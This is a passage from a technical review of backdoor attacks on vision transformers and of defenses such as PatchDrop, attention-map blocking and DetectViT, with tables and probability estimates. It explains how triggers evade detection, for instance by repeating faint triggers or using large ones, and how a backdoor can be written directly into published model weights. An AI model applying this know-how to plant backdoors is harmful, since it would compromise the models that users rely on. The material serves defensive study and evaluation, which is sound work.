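| BadNets patch | 0.091 | 1 | 1 |
| TrojViT | 0.399 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| BadViT | 0.417 | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| DBIA | 0.503 | 5.5 | 4.1 |

In both experiments, the attacks designed to draw attention changed the map more than the ordinary ones, except that BadViT changed it slightly less than BadNets on the ten-class subset of ImageNet. The size of the difference varied a good deal. DBIA changed the map most, partly because its 48-pixel trigger covers as much area as nine image patches.

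If each attention map sums to 1, half the total change is the share of attention that moved between patches. By this measure, the BadNets patch moved less than 5% of the attention in DeiT-Base, yet the attack succeeded 96% of the time. DBIA moved about 25% and succeeded only slightly more often. Ordinary poisoning therefore produced a reliable backdoor with a much smaller shift in attention than the specialized attacks cause.

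A small total shift in attention can still mean a large change at the trigger. If all the attention that moved went to the one patch with the trigger, its weight would rise tenfold, from about 0.5% to 5%. By the earlier formula, this requires a score advantage of only 2.3. The trigger would then receive more attention than any other patch in many images, although the rest of the image would keep 95%. At that weight, a strong value vector could change the prediction, as the earlier example showed.

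Attacks designed to keep the attention map unchanged support the idea that a backdoor can work this way. Wang and colleagues placed faint triggers in parts of the image that already receive much attention. Their attack succeeded 99.97% of the time, with a total change of 0.078, slightly less than that of the BadNets patch. Because their trigger covers many image patches, the result is weaker evidence about small triggers than the single-patch attack in *PASTA*, which also succeeded almost every time. When *PASTA* penalized visible changes and attention changes much more heavily, success fell from 99.7% to 10.8%. Both penalties increased together, so it is unclear which one disabled the backdoor.

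*MEGATRON* does not belong in this group, although its attack is also meant to be hard to notice. Gong and colleagues poisoned only correctly labeled images, using a trigger that increases attention over an area around it, and succeeded about 96% of the time on four datasets. The part of the optimization that increases attention added about 5 points on average, which is less than the 11-point difference between two tests without it on CIFAR-10.

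All these attackers chose how their triggers would affect attention, and they succeeded both when it shifted strongly and when it barely moved. A backdoor can therefore work without capturing attention. The BadNets measurements are more useful for understanding ordinary poisoning, because that trigger was not optimized to cause or prevent a shift in attention. The shift there appears modest, between the two extremes, although averaging may hide stronger responses in a few heads.

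### Writing a backdoor directly into the weights

The attacks above rely on training or optimization, which leaves some doubt about how the finished backdoor works. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) removed that doubt in *DF-LoGiT* by designing the mechanism themselves. Their attacker edits the weights of a published vision transformer, without images, training or changes to the architecture, and publishes the altered version.

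| Model | Attack success | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT-Tiny | 99.85% | 72.1% | 70.9% |
| DeiT-Small | 100% | 79.8% | 79.4% |
| ViT-Base | 100% | 81.0% | 79.7% |

In the altered model, an attention head in the first layer responds to a matching trigger and passes a signal to the class token. The shortcut connections carry this signal through the middle layers, and the last layer converts it into a higher score for the target class. Shen and colleagues measured the signal along the way and found it stayed clearly separate from the values on clean images. When they disabled any one part of the mechanism, the attack stopped working as designed.

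This is direct evidence that attention can carry a trigger signal from a single image patch to the class token. It also shows that one of ViT-Base's 144 heads can be enough. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points, so the models evidently had the capacity for an extra signal unrelated to recognizing images.

A second version responds only when at least two of three triggers are present. On DeiT-Small, it succeeded 98.7% of the time with two or three triggers. With one trigger or none, the model predicted the target class for 0.24% of images on average. This shows that separate heads can carry separate signals for a later layer to combine.

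Data-free backdoors also work in convolutional networks. Shen and colleagues describe DFBA, an earlier attack by Cao and colleagues that edits a convolutional network so that a chain of single neurons carries the trigger signal from the early layers to the output. The signal therefore travels through a chain of local filters in a convolutional network, but through an attention head and then the class token's shortcut connections in a vision transformer.

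Shen and colleagues also tried to transfer DFBA to DeiT-Small, but attack success was zero, and the class token's values hardly differed between clean and triggered images. They attribute this to self-attention, which mixes the trigger's signal with content from the rest of the image before it reaches the class token.

The failed transfer is weak evidence for that explanation, because clean accuracy fell to 2.1%. The model could no longer recognize ordinary images, so the edits may simply have been unsuitable for a transformer. Their own attack also shows that mixing does not have to dilute a signal, since attention can give one token a large weight. A better test would start with a version of DFBA that leaves clean accuracy mostly intact and then follow the trigger signal from layer to layer.

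### Comparing the designed route with a trained one

If ordinary poisoning produced the same mechanism as the hand-built backdoor, the trigger signal would appear in the trained model's class token after the first layer. But in the DeiT-S that Karayalçin and colleagues examined, the class-token direction for a BadNets patch worked only in the last few layers.

Training therefore put that backdoor on a different route, at least for the class token. One likely reason is that fine-tuning starts from a model whose class token already changes mainly in the later layers, so it can reuse those layers for the trigger. Shen and colleagues had no such constraint and could create a path wherever convenient.

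BadViT may be closer to ordinary poisoning, because its attacker changes only the training images, not the training procedure. But its trigger attracts attention even before the model is trained on any poisoned images. A white square may have to acquire its influence during training, which could happen through attention, value vectors or the later layers. Applying the head-by-head test proposed earlier to both triggers in DeiT-T would show whether they come to act through the same parts of the model.

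The hand-built model could also be used to check the measuring tools, because its designers know which head carries the signal and where the signal enters the class token. In a trained model, a researcher has to infer both. If attention rollout, GradRollout or the trigger-direction method missed this known path, a negative result from the same method on a poisoned model would be weak evidence that the model has no such path.

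## Dropping and shuffling image patches as a defense

A defender usually doesn't know what the trigger looks like, which class it leads to or where in the model the backdoor sits. Doan and colleagues proposed a defense that doesn't require knowing any of this. The defender damages an image at random many times and counts how often the model's prediction changes. Some of the damage will remove a small trigger, which returns the prediction from the attacker's class to the real one. A trigger that covers the whole image may survive damage that makes the rest of the picture unrecognizable, so the prediction changes suspiciously rarely.

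In the original experiments, dropping and shuffling image patches worked better as a defense for vision transformers than for convolutional networks. For patch triggers, most of that advantage comes from the transformers' tolerance of missing image patches, which Naseer and colleagues had already found in clean models. In later tests on transformers, the defense mostly failed, though those tests used different settings.

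### Counting changed predictions

The defense divides the image into a grid of square cells. PatchDrop blanks out randomly chosen cells, and PatchShuffle rearranges the cells at random. The grid does not have to match the one a transformer uses. Doan and colleagues used an 8 by 8 grid against BadNets. On a 224-pixel image, each cell is 28 pixels wide, so the cells don't line up with the model's 16-pixel patches.

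Let F(x) be the class that the model predicts for image x. The defender makes T damaged copies with PatchDrop, D_1(x) to D_T(x), and another T with PatchShuffle, S_1(x) to S_T(x), and counts the changed predictions:

C_drop(x) = Σ_t 1[F(D_t(x)) ≠ F(x)]

C_shuffle(x) = Σ_t 1[F(S_t(x)) ≠ F(x)]

The bracketed term is 1 if the prediction changed and 0 if it did not.

The defender first sets a threshold for each test by running both on fewer than 1,000 images known to be clean. The threshold for dropping, k_drop, is typically the 90th percentile of the clean images' counts, and the threshold for shuffling, k_shuffle, is typically the 10th percentile. The defense flags a new image if C_drop is above k_drop or C_shuffle is below k_shuffle.

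Suppose T is 20, and nine out of ten clean images change class at most once under dropping, so k_drop is 1. The defender tests a photograph of a mountain bike with a white square in the corner, which the model classifies as an iPod. In two of the 20 copies, a blank cell covers the square, and the predicted class changes to "mountain bike". Two changes are above the threshold, so the defense flags the photograph.

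Each threshold allows false alarms on up to about 10% of clean images. The two tests probably flag mostly different clean images, because one flags those whose predictions change easily and the other flags those whose predictions rarely change. Running both could therefore flag almost 20% of clean images. But if 98% of clean images never change class under dropping, the 90th percentile is zero, and that test falsely flags only the other 2%.

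### The chance of removing a small trigger

Much of what dropping does to a patch trigger follows from simple probability, whatever the architecture. Suppose the trigger lies inside one of the 64 cells and the defender blanks out six of them, close to the 10% that Doan and colleagues found to work well across their datasets. A given trial then removes the trigger with probability 6/64, or 9.4%. The chance of removing it at least once in T trials is

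1 − (58/64)^T

This is 63% for 10 trials and 86% for 20. If blanking a cell elsewhere never changes the prediction, and removing the trigger always restores the true class, these are also the detection rates for a threshold of zero.

The detection rate falls quickly as the threshold rises, because 20 trials remove the trigger only about twice on average.

| Changes needed to flag an image | Triggered images flagged in 20 trials |
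| --- | --- |
| 1 | 86% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 7 | 0.2% |

The architecture affects this calculation mainly through the model's predictions on clean images. If a few blank cells often change those predictions, the defender has to set a higher threshold and will miss more triggers. The defender can use a threshold of zero if blank cells don't change them.

The same reasoning gives a baseline for the attack success rate. If the defender blanks out a fraction f of the cells, a trigger inside one cell survives in a fraction 1 − f of the images. Success should fall from 100% to about 90% with a tenth of the cells blank, and to 50% with half of them blank. If the trigger straddles several cells, the architecture could explain a smaller or larger fall. Suppose four cells each contain a quarter of the trigger. If the model needs all four quarters, success falls to (1 − f)⁴, which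 is 66% with a tenth of the cells blank. If the model responds to any one quarter, success falls only to 1 − f⁴, or 99.99%.

Doan and colleagues found that attack success on ViT fell significantly after only a slight loss of image content, while on the convolutional networks it was more robust. This could mean that ViT needed the complete trigger and the convolutional networks recognized fragments, such as one corner of the square. But it is unclear how large a fall needs explaining, because Doan and colleagues do not report the trigger's size or how it lined up with the cells.

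In several experiments on convolutional networks, attack success suddenly rose as Doan and colleagues blanked out more of the image. They suggest that the backdoor in these networks relies on a smaller region of the image. That might explain why success falls slowly, but not why it rises, since additional blank cells can only remove more of the trigger. More likely, the networks assigned mostly blank images to the target class. One could test this by blanking out the same cells in images without a trigger and counting how many the model assigns to that class.

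### Detection and false alarms under BadNets

Doan and colleagues tested the defense on the five architectures from their poisoning experiments. For the BadNets trigger, the table gives the detection rate followed by the false alarm rate.

| Dataset | ViT | DeiT | VGG11 | ResNet-18 | BiT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% / 0.5% | 91.9% / 3.8% | 88.1% / 37.1% | 88.8% / 10.7% | 90.0% / 12.3% |
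| GTSRB | 94.9% / 1.2% | 93.6% / 2.3% | 20.2% / 19.3% | 93.8% / 10.0% | 93.9% / 7.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 95.8% / 35.3% | 95.8% / 35.3% | 81.3% / 79.5% | 99.0% / 43.5% | 98.6% / 57.4% |

Detection rates are similar across architectures, except for VGG11. On CIFAR-10, the detection rates of ViT and ResNet-18 differ by about one percentage point, but ResNet-18's false alarm rate is about ten points higher. If 100 of 10,000 incoming images had a trigger, the defense would catch about 90 of them with either model. It would also flag about 50 clean images with ViT and more than 1,000 with ResNet-18.

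This pattern follows from the probability argument. Blanking out the trigger's cell removes the trigger from the image, whichever model is used, so detection should be similar. A transformer more often keeps its prediction on a clean image when cells are blanked out, so it should have fewer false alarms. On this evidence, the defense suits transformers because they classify damaged photographs better, and this advantage doesn't depend on the backdoor working differently inside them.

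The detection rates on CIFAR-10 may also have been about as high as possible. Removing the trigger from an image that really belongs to the target class does not change its prediction, so the drop test has no basis for flagging it. Such images make up 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set, and Doan and colleagues' attack success rates seem to include them. If the detection rates do too, a perfect test would catch about 90% of triggered images, and the rates for all five models were within two points of that.

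On GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, the defense did no better than chance with VGG11, a convolutional network, flagging nearly the same share of clean and triggered images. It worked much better with BiT and ResNet-18, which are also convolutional networks, so whether a model is a transformer or a convolutional network does not fully determine how well the defense works.

### The false alarms on Tiny ImageNet

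Doan and colleagues write that the defense wrongly flags less than 3% of clean images with transformers and more than 10% with convolutional networks. Their Tiny ImageNet results contradict the first figure, since the defense flagged 35% of clean images with both transformers. That rate would make it impractical for most uses. The transformers' advantage in false alarms over ResNet-18 also shrank to 8 points on this dataset, and ResNet-18 had the higher detection rate.

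The false alarm rates of 35% and, for VGG11, nearly 80% are also hard to reconcile with the stated method. A threshold at the 90th percentile should flag at most about 10% of clean images if the images used to set it resemble the test images.

One possible explanation is that Doan and colleagues flagged every image whose prediction changed at least once, a rule they used in a later experiment on filtering training data. The false alarm rate would then be the share of clean images that changed class in any of the T trials, which could easily be large on a dataset with 200 classes and small, blurry pictures. With about 30 trials, this rule would catch 95% of one-cell triggers, close to the rates on GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet. They do not state how many trials they ran, so this explanation is a guess.

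The choice of threshold affects how the architectures compare. If the defender did use the 90th percentile, ResNet-18's false alarm rates of 10.7% and 10.0% on the two smaller datasets would result directly from that choice. A stricter threshold would have lowered them, but it would also have lowered the detection rates. Comparing the detection rates of all five models at the same false alarm rate, say 1%, would avoid this problem. ViT would probably still do best on CIFAR-10, but by an unknown margin.

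### Shuffling against reflections

ReFool's trigger is a reflection that covers the whole image, so blanking out a few cells does little to it. Doan and colleagues shuffled the cells instead. After a shuffle, every cell still contains a piece of the reflection, but the parts of the object are out of order. Attack success on ViT dropped only slightly at every cell size they tried, while clean accuracy dropped significantly. The gap between the two was smaller in the convolutional networks.

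The table again gives the detection rate followed by the false alarm rate.

| Dataset | ViT | DeiT | VGG11 | ResNet-18 | BiT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% / 16.8% | 66.8% / 18.5% | 18.0% / 17.2% | 48.9% / 10.7% | 79.1% / 33.1% |
| GTSRB | 84.1% / 4.4% | 83.6% / 6.4% | 80.0% / 1.5% | 80.2% / 3.4% | 83.3% / 7.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 90.9% / 12.3% | 85.3% / 15.0% | 69.9% / 2.9% | 12.0% / 4.0% | 5.1% / 1.1% |

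Unlike in the BadNets results, the transformers' advantage here is in detection. They also had more false alarms than the convolutional networks on Tiny ImageNet, and the architectures were nearly equal on GTSRB. A VGG11 that detects 70% of reflections with 2.9% false alarms may be more useful than a ViT that detects 91% with 12.3%, depending on how harmful a missed attack is.

Shuffling works only if clean predictions change easily, whereas dropping requires them to be stable, so the same property of a model cannot explain both results. Doan and colleagues found that shuffling reduced clean accuracy more in the transformers than in the convolutional networks. Naseer and colleagues had found the opposite for DeiT on ImageNet.

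Cell size may explain part of the disagreement, since DeiT had performed best on shuffled images when the pieces matched its image patches. Shuffling pieces that are smaller than the patches, or not aligned with them, also scrambles the content of each token. But Doan and colleagues found the defense consistently effective on transformers when the cells were about the same size as the image patches, even though shuffling at that size should have disrupted clean predictions least. Fine-tuning on small images that had been enlarged could also have made the models rely more on the arrangement of the image.

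They suggest that ViT learns to recognize the trigger wherever it appears. The model may not need to do this for reflections, because it could have learned that a faint second image in any one region indicates the target class, and a shuffle leaves many such regions in or near their old positions. Repeating the test with a blended picture visible in only one half of the image would distinguish between these explanations, because a shuffle would then move most of the signal to places where the model had never seen it.

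### Filtering the training data

A defender who trains the model can use the same test to clean the dataset. Doan and colleagues trained each model on poisoned data for 50 epochs, ran the test on the training images, discarded the flagged ones and trained again. They assumed the defender had no images known to be clean from which to set percentiles, so they set k_drop to zero, which discards an image if even one damaged copy changes class.

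The paper also lists a shuffle threshold equal to T. Applied literally, this threshold would discard every image that kept its class in even one shuffled copy, which probably includes most clean photographs. The attack in this experiment used a patch trigger, and the transformers lost almost no clean accuracy, so the drop test was probably the only filter used.

| After filtering and retraining | ViT | DeiT | ResNet-18 | BiT |
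| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success, CIFAR-10 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 15.8% | 10.4% |
| Attack success, GTSRB | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Attack success, Tiny ImageNet | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Change in clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 0.0 points | −0.1 | −4.4 | −1.4 |
| Change in clean accuracy, GTSRB | −0.3 points | −0.6 | −2.3 | −1.8 |
| Change in clean accuracy, Tiny ImageNet | −0.9 points | +1.0 | −3.9 | −8.7 |

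Filtering removed the backdoor from the convolutional networks almost as well as from the transformers. Only ResNet-18 remained slightly backdoored on CIFAR-10, with an attack success rate about 6 points above the target class's 10% share of the test set.

This result suggests more strongly than the detection rates do that the drop test can find nearly all the poisoned images. Koffas, Picek and Conti needed only 100 poisoned images for a successful attack on CIFAR-10. If the filter had missed a tenth of several thousand poisoned images, hundreds would have remained, and the retrained models would probably have learned the backdoor again.

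The loss of clean accuracy varies between architectures for the same reason that the false alarm rate does. A convolutional network changes its prediction for many clean images when they are damaged, so the filter discards them and leaves less data for retraining. The filter probably also discards the most difficult photographs first, which may reduce accuracy more than losing the same number at random. BiT lost 8.7 points on Tiny ImageNet, where the drop test had wrongly flagged 57% of clean test images. VGG11 did worse than ResNet-18 and BiT.

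### Two readings of the BadViT test

Yuan and colleagues tested PatchDrop against BadViT, their attack whose trigger draws the model's attention, and concluded that the defense fails. They used the label changes of 1,000 clean ImageNet photographs to set the threshold, then tested 500 clean and 500 triggered photographs. They reported true positive and true negative rates for each setting.

| Image patches dropped | 10 trials | 50 trials | 100 trials |
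| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 70.9% / 70.7% | 98.4% / 98.0% | 99.6% / 99.6% |
| 2% | 49.1% / 47.9% | 85.2% / 86.2% | 89.6% / 88.6% |
| 5% | 23.0% / 25.9% | 37.5% / 40.3% | 35.9% / 38.1% |
| 10% | 12.8% / 15.0% | 12.4% / 17.2% | 15.0% / 17.4% |

The true positive rate is the share of triggered images that a test detects, and the true negative rate normally means the share of clean images that it correctly leaves alone. If the terms have these meanings, PatchDrop with 1% of the image patches dropped and 100 trials detected 99.6% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 0.4% of clean ones. The defense would then be almost perfect, and the conclusion that it fails would be wrong.

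Yuan and colleagues instead write that the defense flags almost as many clean images as triggered ones, which makes the second number in each pair a false alarm rate. The same setting would then flag 99.6% of all images, triggered or not, and the defense would be useless. In their slides for the paper, they note only that the two rates are at the same level.

The second reading is more plausible. One caption in Doan and colleagues' paper defines the true negative rate as the rate at which clean images are wrongly flagged, although the main text gives the usual definition. Yuan and colleagues may have adopted the caption's version. The second reading also explains why the two numbers differ by less than 5 points in all twelve settings, since a test that cannot tell clean images from triggered ones would flag both equally often.

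Under the usual interpretation, a test that drops 10% of the image patches would flag 12% of triggered images and 83% of clean ones in 50 trials. A defender could then reverse the rule and catch 88% of triggered images, with a false alarm rate of 17%.

Neither reading fits a threshold at the 90th percentile, since the first implies false alarms on up to 85% of clean images and the second on up to 99.6%. The detection rates are also inconsistent with a test that works by removing the trigger. If the model has 196 image patches, dropping 1% removes about two. This would remove a one-patch trigger at least once in about 10% of images after 10 trials and 64% after 100, but the reported detection rates were 71% and 99.6%. The detection rate also fell when more patches were dropped, even though dropping more removes the trigger more often.

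These numbers must therefore come from some other threshold rule, so the experiment is weak evidence about the defense as Doan and colleagues designed it. It also covers only BadViT, so it does not show whether PatchDrop fails against the plain white square.

### A retest with plain and repeated triggers

*PASTA* retested the defense more broadly, applying it to ViT-Base with seven attacks on four datasets, using the percentile thresholds. For its own attack, it tried four ways of placing the trigger. It reports an average detection rate of 10.3% and an average false alarm rate of 9.8%, which is about what a detector would achieve by flagging a tenth of all images at random. Averaging the individual results gives slightly different rates of 9.7% and 9.9%, and excluding the paper's own attack lowers the detection rate to 7.2%.

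Against BadNets, the defense caught 0.6% of triggered images on ten ImageNet classes, 0% on ImageNet, 3.4% on CIFAR-10 and 0.08% on CIFAR-100. These low rates are the most surprising result because Doan and colleagues had caught 90% of triggered images on CIFAR-10 when defending a vision transformer against the same kind of attack.

A separate experiment on the ten ImageNet classes measured how dropping and shuffling affect attack success.

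| Attack | Success before | After dropping | After shuffling | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 99.8% | 58.2% | 55.8% | 0.6% |
| BadViT | 100% | 54.2% | 66.0% | 35.4% |
| DBIA | 100% | 96.4% | 99.6% | 0% |
| Warping | 92.4% | 92.2% | 83.2% | 4.4% |
| PASTA, one trigger | 98.7% | 38.2% | 43.0% | 31.4% |
| PASTA, ten triggers | Not reported | 92.6% | 92.2% | 1.8% |

For BadNets, dropping patches reduced attack success by 42 points, while clean accuracy fell by only 18, from 89.0% to 71.4%. The difference Doan and colleagues observed between triggered and clean images therefore partly reappeared, even though detection failed.

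The amount of dropping may explain how both can be true. The fall in attack success fits a test that removed roughly half of the image patches. A triggered image would then change class in about 50 of 100 trials and rarely in more than 60. Most clean images would change less often, but the threshold depends on the tenth of them that change most often. If those images change class in more than 60 trials, the threshold rises above 60 and the defense misses almost every triggered image. If only 10% of the patches were dropped, a triggered image would change class in about 10 trials, and most clean images in a robust transformer would not change at all. Light dropping could therefore work where heavy dropping fails, if the detection test in *PASTA* removed as much as the experiment on attack success.

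The shuffle test seems to have contributed very little. Two active tests should have flagged close to 20% of clean images, but the defense flagged only about 10%. In the experiment on attack success, most clean images kept their class after shuffling. If at least a tenth of them kept it in every trial, the 10th percentile of class changes would be zero, and no image could fall below it. This would explain why the defense caught only 4.4% of warped images even though the warp usually survived shuffling.

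Some of the failures don't depend on the settings. DBIA's 48-pixel trigger is so large that random dropping rarely removes all of it. Because the trigger in *PASTA* works almost anywhere in the image, the attacker can add it in 10 or 20 places at once. If the defender drops half the image patches, the chance of removing all 10 copies is about one in a thousand. Repeating the trigger reduced the detection rate on CIFAR-10 from 73.4% to 4.0%.

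The 73.4% result, with a false alarm rate of 11.0%, was the best in the retest. It shows that the defense can catch a small trigger in ViT-Base under some conditions. The plain BadNets trigger gave 3.4% with the same dataset and procedure, so results varied greatly between backdoored models.

### A threshold that one small trigger cannot reach

Shen and colleagues tested PatchDrop on the version of their hand-built backdoor that needs at least two of three triggers. They dropped 10% of the image in each of 20 trials and used a threshold of 6, which gave false alarms on 9.04% of clean images. The defense detected 6.15% of images with two triggers and none of those with three.

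These figures are fairly close to what probability alone predicts. With two triggers, removing either one turns the backdoor off. If each trigger fills one image patch, this happens in about 19% of trials, and the chance of it happening more than six times in 20 is about 7%. With three triggers, the defender has to remove two in the same trial, which happens less than 3% of the time and would almost never happen more than six times in 20.

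The test would have missed an ordinary one-patch trigger too. By the earlier calculation, dropping would remove the trigger more than six times in only about 0.2% of images. The low detection rate is therefore weak evidence about the design of this particular backdoor. The rate is low because clean images made it necessary to set a threshold that 20 trials of light dropping would rarely exceed.

More trials would help only if predictions changed in a smaller share of trials for clean images than for triggered ones. With 200 trials, dropping would remove a one-patch trigger about 20 times, but the number of changed predictions for the most fragile clean photographs would also grow about tenfold, from 6 to 60. The prediction for an image with a one-patch trigger changes in about 10% of trials, so the defense works only if the predictions for at least 90% of clean images change less often than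 that.

### What a replication would require

None of these retests repeated the original experiment. Doan and colleagues trained on small datasets and used an 8 by 8 grid, while the later groups used other grids, other amounts of dropping or other attacks. *PASTA* comes closest, with a BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer, but the defense's detection rate there was 3.4% instead of 90.1%. The later tests therefore do not support the claim that the defense reliably detects patch triggers in transformers, though different settings could be the cause.

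The comparison between architectures is untested because all three retests used only transformers. Results from clean models separately support its main premise, that transformers tolerate missing image patches. But how well a transformer tolerates even a few missing patches depends on its training, as the 35% false alarm rate on Tiny ImageNet shows.

A replication could fine-tune ViT-Base and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a square that fits inside one cell of the 8 by 8 grid. It would blank out six cells in each of 30 trials and exclude images of the target class from the test. For either model, removing the trigger should change the prediction at least once in about 95% of triggered images. If ViT-Base came close to that rate with false alarms near 0.5%, the settings used in the retests probably caused the failures there. A much lower detection rate would mean that ViT-Base often keeps predicting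 the target class after the square is gone, perhaps because it treats the blank cell as a trigger.

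## Defenses that use the attention map

Randomly dropping parts of an image removes a small trigger only by chance, so the defender may need dozens of altered copies of every image. If an attention map shows which region produced the prediction, the defender can cover that region and classify the image again, so one altered copy can be enough.

Some newer defenses check whether the model's attention is distributed unusually, without first trying to locate the trigger. This check can reveal an attack even when the trigger covers the whole image.

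### Covering the most influential region

Subramanya and colleagues used GradRollout maps for models with attention and Grad-CAM maps for convolutional networks. Their defense slides a window across the map, adds up the values inside it and picks the position with the highest total, which avoids relying on a single bright point. It then covers that region of the image with a black square and runs the model again. The defender needs no clean images and doesn't have to retrain the model, but the defense also covers the most influential region of every clean image.

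The table shows the results against the hidden-trigger attack, with its 30 by 30 pixel trigger.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-Base | 61.4% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 76.9% |
| CaiT | 81.6% | 31.0% | 81.7% | 74.2% |
| PatchConvNet | 38.4% | 14.4% | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.8% | 37.2% | 73.9% | 63.5% |
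| ResNet-18 | 41.8% | 42.6% | 66.7% | 55.4% |
| VGG16 | 55.0% | 49.0% | 71.6% | 59.0% |

Blocking removed most of the attack's success on all three models with attention, including PatchConvNet, whose only attention layer is the last one. On the ResNets, it slightly increased the attack's success. The increase on ResNet-50 was 12 of 500 images, so it may be chance. Another plausible cause is that the square covers part of the mountain bike and leaves the trigger visible, which reduces support for only the correct class.

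The convolutional networks also lost 10 to 13 points of clean accuracy, although a 30-pixel square covers only 1.8% of the image. Grad-CAM's brightest region on a clean photograph is usually part of the object, so the square hides features the network uses to classify the image. Naseer and colleagues found that transformers tolerate missing regions better. Testing both kinds of model on images with a random square of the same size covered would show how much of the loss comes from the choice of region.

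The defender has to guess the trigger's size. On ViT-Base, Subramanya and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 70 pixels wide. All of them lowered attack success, and the 30-pixel square, which was the same size as the trigger, lowered it most. Accuracy on clean images of the source class varied little.

A larger square can do worse because the window with the highest total is more likely to lie over the object. Suppose each image patch under the trigger has a map value of 1, each patch on the object 0.3 and each background patch 0.05. A 30-pixel window spans the area of about 3.5 patches, so it totals 3.5 over the trigger and about 1 over the object. A 70-pixel window spans the area of about 19 patches. It totals about 4.3 over the trigger and its surroundings but 5.7 over a large object, so the defense covers the object.

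Blocking was much less effective against warping, which has no single location. It lowered attack success on ViT-Base from 41.8% to 36.0%. Covering a random region lowered it to 39.6%, so using the map to choose the region accounted for 3.6 points of the drop, or 18 images.

### Training with missing tokens

Clean accuracy falls because the model was not trained on photographs with a black square over the most informative part. Subramanya and colleagues therefore also covered the most influential 30 by 30 region of each image during training. In a second version, they deleted the corresponding tokens instead. A transformer can process any number of tokens, so the region can be removed without putting a black square in its place.

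| Training of ViT-Base | Attack success before blocking | Attack success after blocking | Source-class accuracy before | Source-class accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 61.4% | 16.4% | 77.4% | 73.2% |
| With covered regions | 59.0% | 12.6% | 79.8% | 76.4% |
| With dropped tokens | 42.0% | 8.0% | 88.3% | 82.7% |

Token dropping weakened the backdoor by 19 points even before the defender blocked anything. The proposed reason is that the model learns to use larger parts of the image instead of one small region. The effect on the poisoned images may also matter. The hidden-trigger attack relies on their features matching those of triggered images, and dropping some of their tokens probably disrupts that match.

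The third row may not be fully comparable with the other two. No whole number of images out of 500 gives its unrounded accuracy of 88.33%, but 265 out of 300 does. The row may therefore average six pairs of classes instead of ten, and easier pairs could explain part of the 11-point gain in accuracy.

### A retest with other triggers

*PASTA* applied test-time blocking to backdoored ViT-Base models on four datasets. Before blocking, the hidden-trigger attack succeeded 70% to 83% of the time, and every other attack in the table succeeded at least 92% of the time. The table's last row shows the paper's own attack with ten copies of its faint trigger.

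| Attack success after blocking | Ten ImageNet classes | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 11.8% | 3.0% | 33.6% | 1.6% |
| Hidden trigger | 50.0% | 72.2% | 56.0% | 81.6% |
| Warping | 78.4% | 88.8% | 14.5% | 1.6% |
| BadViT | 52.0% | 98.4% | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| TrojViT | 94.8% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| DBIA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Faint trigger, ten copies | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.99% |

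Blocking worked well against the plain BadNets patch but failed against most of the attacks designed for transformers. Some of these attacks use triggers that are too large or too spread out for one square to cover. DBIA's trigger is 48 pixels wide, so a 30-pixel square hides at most 39% of it. TrojViT and the repeated faint trigger occupy several image patches, so covering one leaves the others visible.

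A single copy of the faint trigger also survived blocking on ImageNet, probably because the attacker trained the model to keep its attention map nearly unchanged.

BadViT is harder to explain because its trigger fills one image patch and draws attention to itself, so blocking should find and hide it. The blocking square may be slightly misplaced, leaving a strip of the trigger visible, and a strong trigger might still work from that strip. The results fit this explanation. Blocking halved the success rate on the ten ImageNet classes, where the trigger's norm was 42, but did almost nothing on the other datasets, where the norm was between 69 and 209. Recording how much of the trigger each square covered would test this explanation.

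The hidden-trigger result also differs. Attack success on ViT-Base fell by 45 points in the original experiment but by only 9 points on ImageNet in the retest. The retest fine-tuned the transformer instead of freezing it and may have used a smaller square. A square the size of one image patch would cover only 28% of a 30-pixel-wide trigger.

Attack success for warping on the CIFAR datasets fell from above 99% to 14.5% and 1.6%, even though one square cannot cover a distortion of the whole image. Clean accuracy fell by 20 and 17 points in the same models, so the black square probably disrupted their predictions wherever it was. This disruption may also explain some of the defense's success against BadNets on these datasets, but *PASTA* did not include a random square as a control. Clean accuracy also fell from 78.0% to 67.0% in the BadViT model on ImageNet.

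If a trigger is repeated across the image, the defender could cover one region, compute a new map and repeat until the prediction stops changing. Covering ten image patches would remove only 5% of a 224-pixel image, which many transformers can tolerate. Repeated covering would not help when the map misses the trigger, and *PASTA* tested only a single block.

### Comparing attention heads

DetectViT, the detector by Huang and colleagues, flags suspicious images without locating the trigger. It uses the class token's attention to the image patches in each head and layer. On clean images, heads usually attend to somewhat different regions and concentrate their attention to a similar degree. According to Huang and colleagues, triggers disturb this pattern in two ways.

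In complete capture, nearly all attention heads focus on the same conspicuous patch. In partial capture, a faint pattern over the whole image causes some heads to focus on a few patches and others to spread their attention widely.

Let a_h be the attention of head h over the N image patches, rescaled to add up to 1. The first score measures how similar the heads are, using the average cosine similarity over all pairs of heads in a layer:

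consistency = average over pairs (h, k) of (a_h · a_k) / (‖a_h‖ ‖a_k‖)

The second uses entropy, which is low when a head concentrates on few patches and high when it spreads its attention:

E_h = −Σ_i a_h,i ln a_h,i

spread = variance of E_h over the heads

DetectViT takes the highest value of each score across all layers. It flags an image if either maximum is more than three standard deviations above the average for a small set of clean images, usually 128. The clean images can come from an unrelated dataset.

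An example shows why the defense needs both scores. Suppose all 12 heads of a ViT-Base layer give 94% of their attention to the same patch and divide the rest evenly among the other 195. The consistency is 1, but every head has an entropy of about 0.54, so the variance of entropy across heads is zero. If six of the heads instead spread their attention evenly over all 196 patches, their entropy is 5.28 and the variance rises to 5.6.

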